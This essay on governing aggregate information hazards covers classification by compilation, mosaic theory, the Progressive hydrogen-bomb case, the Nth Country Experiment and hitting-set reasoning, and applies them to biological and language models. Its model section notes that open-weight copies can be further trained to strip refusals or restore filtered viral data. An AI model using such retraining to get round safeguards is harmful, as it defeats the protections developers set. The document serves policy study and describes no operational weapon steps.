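# Governing hazardous knowledge that only becomes dangerous when pieces are combined

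## Background: how harmless pieces of knowledge can add up to a danger

Aggregate risk is the danger that a collection of information poses beyond the danger of its individual items. For a low-stakes example, suppose a company plans to announce a merger and wants to keep it secret until then. Its shared leave calendar shows the entire press office working in the second week of May, when half of them are usually on holiday. The travel desk has booked a hotel ballroom in Lyon, where the company has no office. A printer will deliver two hundred display boards to the same hotel that Tuesday evening. The personnel department, the travel desk and the warehouse would share these details with anyone who asked, and each would be right that its own record gives nothing away. But someone with all three records could be fairly sure that the company will announce something large in Lyon on Wednesday.

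Each office took care to check whether its own document could do harm, but no office was responsible for assessing the three together. Governments have a rule for this problem called classification by compilation, which lets them classify a collection even when every item in it is unclassified. In the life sciences, the items are papers, genome sequences and laboratory measurements. Nearly all of them are useful and many are public, but the fear is that together they could help someone cause an epidemic.

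### Collecting, completing and inferring

Combining can create danger in three ways: by collecting, by completing and by inferring.

Collecting scattered public information saves others the time and skill it takes to find it and to tell the good from the worthless. A patient rival could have gathered the three facts about Lyon one telephone call at a time, but a clerk who staples the documents together spares the rival that work. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, considers this from the attacker's side. There are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the one most likely to work, and anyone who points to a promising few shortens the search. Bostrom concludes that further discussion of an idea can add to the risk even when the idea is already public. This is a fair answer to the usual defence of a compilation, that everything in it is on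 the internet anyway, but it doesn't establish how much labour a given compilation saves, which may be very little.

In completing, one item supplies the last missing step. If the rival already knows about the merger and about Lyon and lacks only the day, the delivery date completes the secret, though it is worthless to everyone else. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) also describes biological knowledge as pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, because it removes most of the difficulty. A result that was safe to print ten years ago may therefore become the last missing piece once other people have published the rest, or once a technique has become cheap. The hardest piece may also be tacit knowledge rather than an experimental result,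 meaning the practical know-how that laboratory workers acquire by doing the work and seldom write down.

Inferring means finding a relation in the combined items that none of them states. None of the three documents, for instance, mentions an announcement. Much of science works this way. A hundred thousand patient records can show that a drug damages the heart, even though no single record can. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) how contextual labels link data from different experiments and so make large-scale statistical analysis possible. They want more of this linking, with good reason, but it would reveal harmful patterns as readily as helpful ones.

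The difference matters when someone proposes withholding information. Withholding the missing piece works against completing until someone else finds it. Withholding does little against collecting, because the items are already public and only the selection can still be withheld. There may be no single item worth withholding to prevent inferring, because the pattern remains even if any one record is removed. Real cases usually mix these types. For example, Lewis and colleagues point out that in one of the two bird flu papers that set off a long dispute in 2011 and 2012, every mutation already occurred in wild strains of the virus, though not all in the same strain.

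### Information hazard, dual use and gain of function

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause it. This excludes lies and errors, which do a different kind of damage. He distinguishes several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, sometimes just from a demonstration that something can be done. An attention hazard arises when someone singles out a potent possibility from among things already known. Trying to suppress such an idea can backfire, since an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. Aggregate risk is also an information hazard, but it comes from a set of pieces of information rather than a single piece.

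Lewis and colleagues applied the concept to biology, where they argue that information, more than physical material, is increasingly the main security concern. They consider information highly hazardous only if it gives someone a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. The hazard also depends on who the adversaries are. If they are few and expert, one can share a fact that is easy to rediscover, because they already know it or soon will, but if they are many and unskilled, most of them may never work it out alone. By that reasoning, a compilation of public material, which adds little to what an expert knows, matters most where the feared adversaries are numerous and not very capable.

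Dual-use research is legitimate research that can serve both good and harmful ends. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an Australian group that was looking for a way to control mouse populations and reported in 2001 that a modified form of mousepox, a relative of smallpox, killed vaccinated mice. Some readers thought the paper taught attackers how to get round a vaccine and should never have been published. Others thought it helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and by prompting work on drugs. Both readings are reasonable, which is why Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone can clearly separate the dangerous part of biology from the rest.

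Policy therefore uses a narrower term, dual-use research of concern. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the American research institute RAND, cites the US government's definition: life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply, "with no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The condition about modification fits a finding that is dangerous as it stands, so a reviewer who applied it correctly would let through a harmless-looking finding that becomes dangerous only when combined with others.

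*Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) uses "gain of function" for any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations often occur in nature, and scientists also produce them in the laboratory. The dispute is over experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. Since July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has governed this work in the United States, replacing the dual-use policies of 2012 to 2024. To count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" under the policy, work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, which include greater harm, greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct agent. It must also be capable of causing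 significant negative consequences for society. The policy expressly allows an information hazard to count as such a consequence, so a reviewer may consider the spread of the resulting knowledge as well as the escape of the virus.

### How a model learns, and what it compiles

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next word. (The units are really tokens, which are often parts of words.) Training begins with random weights. A computer runs a passage through the model and computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The computer then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and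 repeats the process over trillions of words. Nobody enters any facts, but a model cannot predict the next word of a chemistry textbook well unless its weights come to reflect a good deal of chemistry.

Biological models learn in much the same way from other alphabets: the four letters of DNA, or the twenty amino acids that make up most proteins. Some predict the next letter, and others predict letters that the trainers have blanked out. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained on about nine trillion base pairs, or letters of DNA, from all domains of life (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). The National Academies explain that such models need this much data because the underlying rules of biology are mostly unknown. A program for chess or Go can improve without new data because its designers know all the rules.

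A model's abilities therefore depend heavily on its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two early uses of data filtering, the removal of chosen material before training. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left out viral proteins, and those of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Both models then did poorly on tasks involving such viruses.

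In this sense a model is a compilation of its training data. Its weights hold regularities, along with some passages word for word, but it has no table of contents that anyone could read. It also combines knowledge in all three ways. A user can ask one question and receive material that was scattered over dozens of papers. The answer can address the exact step where that user is stuck, which no printed collection can do. A model can also infer something new. Chan and colleagues describe a fluorescent protein that ESM3 generated and that worked in the laboratory, although its sequence matched that of its nearest known relative at only 58% of positions. The protein was not in the training data; the model produced it from patterns across very many others. This is still a long way from a weapon, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human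 pathogen from start to finish and then confirmed it by experiment.

The National Academies and Bloomfield and colleagues disagree about how feasible it is to identify the data behind a dangerous ability. The National Academies think it is infeasible to identify in advance which data points to remove to block risky predictions while preserving beneficial ones, because it is hard to trace a prediction back to features of the data. The main alternative is to exclude large swaths of data, which they consider impractical and harmful to research. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the worst abilities to depend on a narrow class of functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does as opposed to its sequence, and such data are easier to separate out. They also concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their scheme would need revision if this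 proved to be generally true. The ESM3 and Evo 2 results don't show which view is right, because in both cases the developers removed a whole category of data at once.

Control over a finished model depends on where its weights are. If the developer keeps them on its own computers and lets users send in questions, it can refuse requests, watch for misuse, retrain the model or withdraw it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its weights. The developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can train it further to remove its refusals or add material the developer left out. Researchers have added such material to Evo 2. Bloomfield and colleagues report that after further training on viruses that infect humans, the model became better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses that it had not seen.

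Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones closely. Of those that the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, and they found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could obtain it. Open source may refer to code as well as weights, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many dangerous models can no longer be withdrawn.

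### Five places to act

Someone who wants to reduce aggregate risk can act on the experiment, the paper, the dataset, the training data or the finished model.

An experiment is controlled by the scientist who proposes it, the institution that houses it and the funder that pays for it. The U.S. government influences research mainly through its grants, which do not reach everyone. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of the country's research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The government's 2026 prohibition also excludes purely computational work, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

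Authors control a paper until they submit it, and editors and publishers then decide whether to publish it. Many journals check manuscripts for dual-use risk, but WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) describes these checks as voluntary and uneven, with no international standard for weighing risk against benefit.

A dataset belongs at first to the laboratory or company that produced it. Once it is in a public repository, the agency that runs the repository sets the terms of access. The National Academies note that private owners have no duty to deposit their data in a national repository and are responsible for securing that data themselves.

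A model's developer chooses its training data, and anyone who does further training on an open-weight copy chooses the data for that training. The developer controls the finished model while the weights stay on the developer's machines, but after an open release, control passes to everyone who has a copy.

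## Deciding whether a collection is more dangerous than its parts

Before withholding a paper or restricting a dataset, someone has to judge whether the collection is more dangerous than its individual items. The United States government has made this judgment about its own secrets for decades, leaving a public record of rules, lawsuits and disagreements among officials. Most of that record concerns weapons and intelligence, but much of the reasoning also applies to biology.

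### The test in American secrecy law

Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the current test. President Obama signed the order, and the Trump and Biden administrations kept it. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that itself qualifies for secrecy under the order and that no individual item already reveals.

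To be classified, information must fall into one of the order's categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters relating to national security. An official with the power to classify must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do. If there is significant doubt, the official must leave the information unclassified.

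In the Lyon example, the added association is the conclusion about Wednesday's announcement. A reviewer would write that conclusion down, check that no single record reveals it, and then ask whether it deserves protection. A list of all the company's hotel bookings that year would fail the test, however long it was, unless the bookings together showed something that no single booking did. The test is useful because it requires the reviewer to name what the collection reveals. Someone who objects only that a set of virus papers "adds up to something" has not yet met that requirement.

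However, the test does not cover all aggregate risk. It fits inferring well, and it fits completing when the finished set shows how the pieces relate. It does not fit collecting, which reveals no new association. The test also applies only to information that the government owns, controls, produced, or commissioned, so it does not cover a university biologist who writes a review article from published papers without a government contract.

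Even within government, the test leaves much to judgment. In July 2008 the Chief of Naval Operations told Navy officials to consider classification by compilation whenever they updated their guides, because so much data was on Navy networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, responded that the policy is easy to misuse because it depends on subjective factors even more than ordinary classification does.

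### Quist's objection

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, made the most thorough case against classifying compilations in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991). He pointed out that if the individual items are unprotected, an adversary can obtain and compile them too. Classifying the government's own compilation then costs money without protecting anything. It also damages the credibility of the classification system, because people see officials guarding something that obviously cannot be guarded.

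Quist built his alternative on a Department of Energy rule, sometimes called the keystone principle, that nobody may divide classified information so finely that every piece is unclassified. If someone cuts up a secret drawing, at least one key piece must stay secret. So when a compilation of unclassified items reveals a secret, someone has already made a mistake by releasing an item that needed protection. Quist therefore accepts that pieces can add up to a danger, but to prevent it, he says classifiers must review each piece on the assumption that every reader is highly qualified and already knows all the related unclassified material.

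Quist also offers a much weaker argument from arithmetic. He reasons that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage, and any number of zeros add up to zero. But this assumes that damages add, when the dispute is about collections that do more damage than the sum of their items. It also fits badly with the keystone principle, because if a set of items reveals a secret, then by his own account the damage from at least one of them was never zero.

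Defenders of classification by compilation reply that a collection can reveal trends. The Department of Defense published the unclassified titles of its technical reports in a regular bulletin, but later began classifying the bulletin because the titles together showed the direction of military research. In a later chapter of the same title, Quist answers that if the trend is secret and the titles reveal it, the department should classify the titles. In 1976 a court ordered the department to release all the unclassified entries. In 1987 an appeals court accepted the compilation argument in principle but sent the case back for more facts, including whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available in public libraries. If most of them did, classifying the bulletin would have protected little information.

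The other reply is that a compilation saves labour. Quist considered an exception for compilations that took substantial effort. As a possible threshold, he pointed to 15 person-years of work, a guideline that officials of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had used when considering what to declassify. He rejected the exception because such compiling is clerical work, and because copyright and trade secret law mostly don't protect effort alone. The legal comparison is unconvincing because those laws settle who may profit from a work, which has little to do with how quickly an enemy can act on it. Quist himself writes that one reason to classify information is to make an adversary spend resources getting it, and a month of library work delays an adversary whether a clerk or a chemist does it. A better reason to doubt the exception today is that software has made clerical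 collecting so easy that a plain list saves much less labour than it did in 1991.

Quist's rule also applies only when the compiler has added nothing of substance, as with a township map drawn from public land records. If an expert has selected the reliable data or added critical comments, officials may classify the result because of what the expert added. Review articles and carefully labelled datasets, the scientific compilations that people worry about most, contain this kind of expert work. The claim that an adversary could compile the items unaided is also least true of them, since the adversary would need the same expertise.

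The keystone principle is also hard to transfer to open science because nobody can decide in advance which pieces to hold back, as the owner of a weapons programme can. Biology is spread across thousands of laboratories in many countries, and most of the pieces are already in print. An editor can still follow Quist's advice by asking what a well-read expert could do with the next paper, given everything published so far.

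A newspaper reporter asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. The Army refused, although under its own regulation the rating of a single unit was unclassified. A district court ordered the ratings released, noting that different people could have asked for them one unit at a time. In 1982 an appeals court reversed that decision, largely out of deference to the Army. By then the Army had taken Quist's route and rewritten its regulation so that the rating of even one unit was Confidential.

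### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known attempt to suppress a compilation began in February 1979, when the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Morland maintained that all his information came from unclassified sources. An editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued on March 8.

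The government conceded that some of the information was public but saw danger in the exposition of "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government in a sworn statement, which said that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the same material, and that other countries already had it or could get it.

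In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government. He found concepts in Morland's article that he could not find in public sources. Where public sources did exist, they were scattered, and the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in print. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to tell relevant information from irrelevant, ask the right questions and guess well. Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and build a bomb sooner.

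These findings mix two claims. The first is that the article contained something new, which would justify suppressing the new part even without any compilation. The second is that skilled selection from public sources had produced something more dangerous than the sources. Only the second claim concerns aggregate risk, and Warren never said whether it would have justified suppression on its own.

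He decided the case by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the mistake. Wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this the "disparity of risk" and on March 26 issued an injunction, an order forbidding publication. As far as he knew, it was the first prior restraint of its kind in American history. His comparison leaves out how likely each mistake was to have its worst result. Without some estimate of how much sooner a country would get the bomb because of the article, the same reasoning would justify suppressing anything with a conceivable link to a catastrophe.

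The government also had the support of an unusual statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts all data on the design of atomic weapons, whoever produces it. Goodale (1979) noted in *'Born Classified'* that under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had ever classified the information or taken it from the government. Biology has no equivalent law, but the Federation of American Scientists drew this parallel in a brief to the court. It suggested that recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. The Federation urged the parties to settle outside court, and Warren offered them a panel of five mediators before he issued the injunction.

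The government's case collapsed within six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator that the information was already in published sources. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers then printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who followed nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the secret in a letter to another senator about the case. A small newspaper in Madison published the whole letter in September, and the government dropped its suit the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. By then the magazine's legal costs had reached $150,000. It printed Morland's article in November.

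Events supported Quist's view of enforcement. The injunction bound the magazine but could not stop Hansen from doing his own research. The lawsuit may even have backfired in the way Bostrom warned of and helped Hansen, because anyone who followed it could infer that Morland had got something important right.

It is less clear that a determined amateur could have done it all from properly public sources. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, The Progressive's own account, reports that the government admitted it had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as secret as the article and put them on library shelves. If so, someone had already released the crucial information by accident. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a news report from the time, says officials also suspected that sympathetic scientists at government laboratories had helped the writers. The government had better evidence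 of what public sources alone could yield, from a 1960s exercise called the Nth Country Experiment. No appeals court ever ruled on whether Warren was right.

### Mosaic theory and the judges

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, and the agency may refuse if a record is properly classified. Agencies often defend a refusal with mosaic theory, the argument that they may withhold a harmless-looking item because an adversary could combine it with others. This differs from classification by compilation, which protects a collection but leaves the individual items unrestricted.

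Some of these arguments are specific enough for an outsider to check. The Department of Justice's guide to the exemption for classified records describes a 2017 case about an alphabetical list of countries with some names removed. The State Department argued that a knowledgeable reader could predict which country belonged in a gap in the list, and the court agreed.

Judges accept that any prediction of harm to national security is "speculative to some extent". They ask only whether the agency's judgment is reasonable, specific, plausible and made in good faith, and they need not agree with it. One court held in 1998 that the result of combining the items does not have to be self-evident. In 2007 an appeals court let the CIA withhold two of President Johnson's daily intelligence briefings, which were then about 40 years old. The court explained that judges are "poorly positioned" to evaluate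 the agency's claims (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Ninth Circuit Judges Defer to CIA on Daily Briefs*, 2007). But it refused to exempt all such briefings as a class, so the CIA has to justify withholding each one separately (Aftergood, *President’s Daily Briefs May Be Withheld, Court Rules*, 2007).

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, made the standard criticism in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Yale Law Journal, December 2005). He considers the mosaic theory "essentially valid", according to the abstract, but objects that agencies apply it in ways nobody can falsify. He told WNYC Studios shortly before publication that any item might become dangerous in the context of another, so the argument extends to "pretty much anything". A requester cannot disprove a claim that an unknown adversary might use the information in an unknown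 way. Pozen suspected that agencies would therefore turn to the theory when they knew their other arguments were weak.

In Pozen's worst example, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public after the attacks of September 11, 2001, arguing that details from different hearings might fit together. The court accepted this for every hearing in the class without examining any of them individually, and said that it could not itself see the mosaic. Pozen found this a strange reason to defer, and asked why a court should be less able than anyone else to see such a pattern. Intelligence agencies often know about other pieces that judges do not, but they can show those pieces to a judge in private, so their extra knowledge doesn't explain why the judge should rule without seeing them.

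By 2005 Pozen knew of only one Freedom of Information Act case in which the government had relied on mosaic theory and lost. A reporter had asked how often the FBI used warrants that allow it to search a place without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could adjust their behaviour if they knew the totals. The court examined how that would work, found the claim too weak and ordered the government to release the totals. This record doesn't by itself prove that judges are especially lenient towards mosaic arguments, because, as Pozen noted, the government wins most national security cases of any kind.

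Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, separates the idea that harmless pieces of information can become dangerous in combination, which nobody disputes, from the use of that idea to argue for secrecy. The same distinction is useful to companies and regulators dealing with biological data. A case for withholding a harmless measurement because it might matter in combination should also name the combination, show which other pieces are already available, and describe who could put them together. If those details are themselves hazardous, the person making the case can give them to a reviewer in confidence, as an agency can with a judge.

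### Counting instead of judging

A regulator can avoid much of this argument by setting a numerical threshold. Quist describes a puzzle that classifiers used to discuss, in which the location of one American missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. Nobody could say how to classify 23 locations, or 499. He found the same problem in real guidance that made a "substantially complete" inventory of communications equipment secret without defining the phrase. One official might draw the line at 75% and another at 99%.

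The Justice Department drew such lines in its 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data. The rule prohibits or restricts transactions that would give certain foreign countries, including China and Russia, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of data about Americans. It applies above these numbers:

| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other human molecular data, such as proteins and RNA | 1,000 people |
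| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as names with device numbers | 100,000 people |

A set of genomes therefore crosses the threshold when it includes a 101st person. When a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest applicable threshold governs. The count adds together all transactions between the same two parties over the previous twelve months, so a company cannot escape the rule by sending 60 genomes in March and 60 in April. Removing names or encrypting the data does not change the count.

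A threshold of 100 genomes is arbitrary and could as well have been 80 or 150, but it lets a company know in advance whether the rule applies to it, and an inspector can check by counting. Nobody has to imagine an adversary or trust an agency's description of one. Thresholds suit data that becomes more valuable with quantity, such as data used to find statistical patterns across many people. They work very badly when the danger is that someone will find the missing piece of something hazardous, because a single item may then matter more than ten thousand others.

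A buyer can also still exceed the threshold by splitting its purchases. If two unconnected companies each send it 90 genomes, both stay under the threshold, but the buyer ends up with 180. The rule forbids deliberate evasion, but the companies may not know about each other. The district court noticed the same weakness in the Army's case, where several people could each have asked for one rating. The rule as written also wouldn't work as a model for pathogens. It protects Americans from foreign exploitation of their personal data, and its definition of human molecular data excludes pathogen data embedded in human datasets. A similar scheme for viruses would need thresholds based on what someone could do with the measurements.

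### The aggregation problem in databases

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in the 1980s, when they designed databases for military users with different security clearances. They defined the aggregation problem as one in which a set of items needs a higher classification than any item in it. The usual example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, where any one number is harmless but the whole book reveals the agency's size and organisation. The computer scientists distinguished the aggregation problem from the inference problem, in which a user deduces a particular forbidden fact from permitted data.

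When the secret is how items are related, a designer can protect the relation and leave the items open. A database might let everyone see a list of employees and a list of projects, and restrict only the table that links them. Quist recounts a case in which a court reached a similar solution in 1978. The National Security Council had refused to release a dated, chronological list of its policy studies, on the grounds that foreign analysts would learn from even the unclassified titles how the president reacted to events. The court upheld the refusal but left the requester free to seek an edited list of the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Much of the secret was in the dates and the order, so the titles might do little harm without them.

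When the danger comes from quantity, the database must record what each user has already received. David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a well-known version of this approach for financial firms in 1989. A consultant may start with any bank's files but, after reading them, can no longer open the files of that bank's competitors. A database of hazardous items could likewise block the request that would complete a dangerous set.

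Such records fail if two users pool their answers, or if one user already has the missing item from elsewhere. Quist found a similar problem when he considered treating a hundred different Confidential items as equivalent to one Secret item. The idea seemed sound in theory, but an employee cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and would then know Secret information without anyone having broken a rule. He concluded that the practical obstacles might rule out general use of the idea.

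Refusals can also reveal information. If a user who holds item A can get everything except D, the user learns that D goes with A. An appeals court made the same point about the CIA in 2004, saying that when the pattern of an agency's answers would reveal a secret, the agency can protect it only by staying silent every time. An AI model's refusals can reveal information in the same way if it answers most questions on a subject and refuses a few. Refusing more questions hides the dangerous ones better, but it also denies answers to more legitimate users.

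### Breaking dangerous combinations at the lowest cost

Suppose a reviewer somehow knows exactly which combinations of items are dangerous. The reviewer must then withhold at least one item from each combination while losing as little useful information as possible. For example, take four items, A, B, C and D, with usefulness 10, 2, 4 and 3. Any set that contains A, B and C, or A and D, reveals the secret, and no other set does.

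Withholding A breaks both combinations but loses 10 in usefulness. If the reviewer releases A, they must withhold D to break the pair of A and D, which loses 3. They must also withhold B or C to break the other combination, and withholding B loses less, at 2. The best choice is therefore to withhold B and D, for a total loss of 5. A stays available even though it appears in every dangerous combination, because it is the most useful item.

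Now suppose that someone else has already published D. Withholding D is no longer possible, so only withholding A can break the pair, and the cost rises to 10. The reviewer can release B and C, since neither is dangerous without A. Nothing about A itself has changed, but it was safe to release before and is unsafe now. The answer for other starting points follows in the same way:

| Already public | Cheapest items to withhold | Cost |
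|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B and D | 5 |
| A | B and D | 5 |
| B | C and D | 7 |
| D | A | 10 |
| A and D | Nothing works | – |

An item's risk therefore depends on what else is public, and a reviewer who scores items separately will get some of them wrong. The order of events also matters. Releasing A and withholding B and D sacrifices the least, but it works only until someone else publishes D, and by then A will be very hard to take back. Executive Order 13526 reflects this difficulty by letting officials reclassify information they have properly released only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it.

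Withholding A from the start loses 5 more units of usefulness than withholding B and D, but it protects the secret even if someone else publishes D. Let p be the probability that someone else publishes D, and H the harm if the secret comes out, measured on the same scale as usefulness. Assume that nobody else will publish the other items. Releasing A and withholding B and D then has an expected loss of about 5 + pH, while withholding A loses 10 whatever happens to D. Withholding A is therefore better when pH is greater than about 5. If H is 100, that means when p is greater than about one in twenty.

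With four items there are only 16 possible sets to withhold, and a person can check them all. Each further item doubles the number, so 40 items give about a trillion sets. Finding the set that includes at least one item from every dangerous combination, with the least loss of usefulness, is called the minimum-cost hitting set problem. It is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that finds the best answer quickly in every case. Shortcuts often do well. One repeatedly withholds the item that breaks the most remaining combinations per unit of usefulness lost. In the example it picks B and then D, which is the best answer, but on other collections it can miss by a wide margin.

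The computation is the easier part because it starts from a complete list of dangerous combinations, which no reviewer of scientific papers has. A thousand papers contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. A reviewer who spent one minute on each set of three would need more than 300 years of nonstop work. Experts can narrow the search by starting from the abilities they fear and working backwards to the papers that would supply them. But their list would be far more hazardous than most of the papers on it, and they would have to keep it from many of the scientists whose publications it governed.

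## Estimating what assembly from public sources adds

Even with a complete list of dangerous combinations, a reviewer would not know how much harm each one could do. Whether to withhold an assembled collection depends on how much more someone could do with it than with what they could already find. If the difference is tiny, withholding the collection deprives honest users of it and does little to protect anyone.

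### Uplift and the comparison group

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with a given source of help than with what was already available. Suppose the merging company wants to measure the uplift from the stapled file about Lyon. It gives the file to fifty people and asks fifty others to find out what they can by telephone. If forty people in the first group and thirty in the second name the right day, the file has added only twenty percentage points, and the company's main problem is how much its offices reveal by telephone.

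Uplift can be expressed as a difference (80% minus 60%) or as a ratio (80% divided by 60%, or about 1.3), and the two can give opposite impressions. Help that raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 quadruples it but adds only three successes per thousand attempts. Help that raises it from 50% to 70% adds two hundred, although the ratio is only 1.4. If N people try, and p₁ and p₀ are their chances with and without the help, the expected number of extra successes is N(p₁ − p₀). A regulator therefore needs the difference and some idea of N. Trials with recruited volunteers don't measure N, which may grow if the help encourages more people to try.

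The choice of comparison group can make the same product look risky or harmless. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compare people who have an AI model with people who have "public tools alone", in practice an ordinary search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares two models, describing a small trial of whether the company's new model, Beam, helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that the trial covered a single pathogen.

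Comparing a new model with an existing one makes sense for a release decision, because withholding it changes little if people can already use an equally helpful one. But suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that raises a novice's chances by 10% over the previous one. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet by the tenth release the novice's chances have multiplied by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. To detect this cumulative increase, a regulator would also need to compare each model with a fixed baseline.

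### The Nth Country Experiment

The judge in the *Progressive* case had to guess how far a diligent reader could get with public sources. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had begun testing this in 1964, when it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secrets. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might get the bomb next. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

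The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, has reconstructed the project, mainly from a 1967 summary report. The designers could read anything in the open literature and use Livermore's computers and unclassified technical help. They had to avoid classified information and communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. Their design had to have a "militarily significant" yield, and a few such bombs had to be enough to change a small nation's foreign relations. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took three because the physicists worked on it part-time. The total effort was about three person-years.

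Nobody built the bomb, and the project ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. The designers learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the summary report, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one that made the summary famous. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, it drew attention when it became widely known in 2003 because an official study had concluded that there were essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons. When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also produced only a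 design, and the report estimated that a country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus several hundred staff. But two Livermore reviewers noted that the designers had chosen the harder of two known types of bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem, and that a government might care more about quick results.

Outsiders can't check the verdict because the Energy Department withheld most of the design when it released part of the report in 1995, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). The Nuclear Museum concludes that it remains undetermined whether the design would have worked. Frank told his audiences that the experiment had succeeded, but he is the only witness the public can consult about the design's quality. The report also lists possible security leaks that the designers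 came across in the laboratory and in print, but reviewers blacked out the details, so outsiders can't tell how much those leaks helped.

Even so, the experiment puts the work of assembly at roughly three person-years for very able people. A list of the right publications would have saved a country some unknown part of that work. The Energy Department evidently thinks the saving matters, because it withheld every entry in the designers' bibliography even though all the publications were unclassified. Three person-years is well below the 15 that Quist considered as a possible threshold for protecting a compilation.

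### Public inputs and new results

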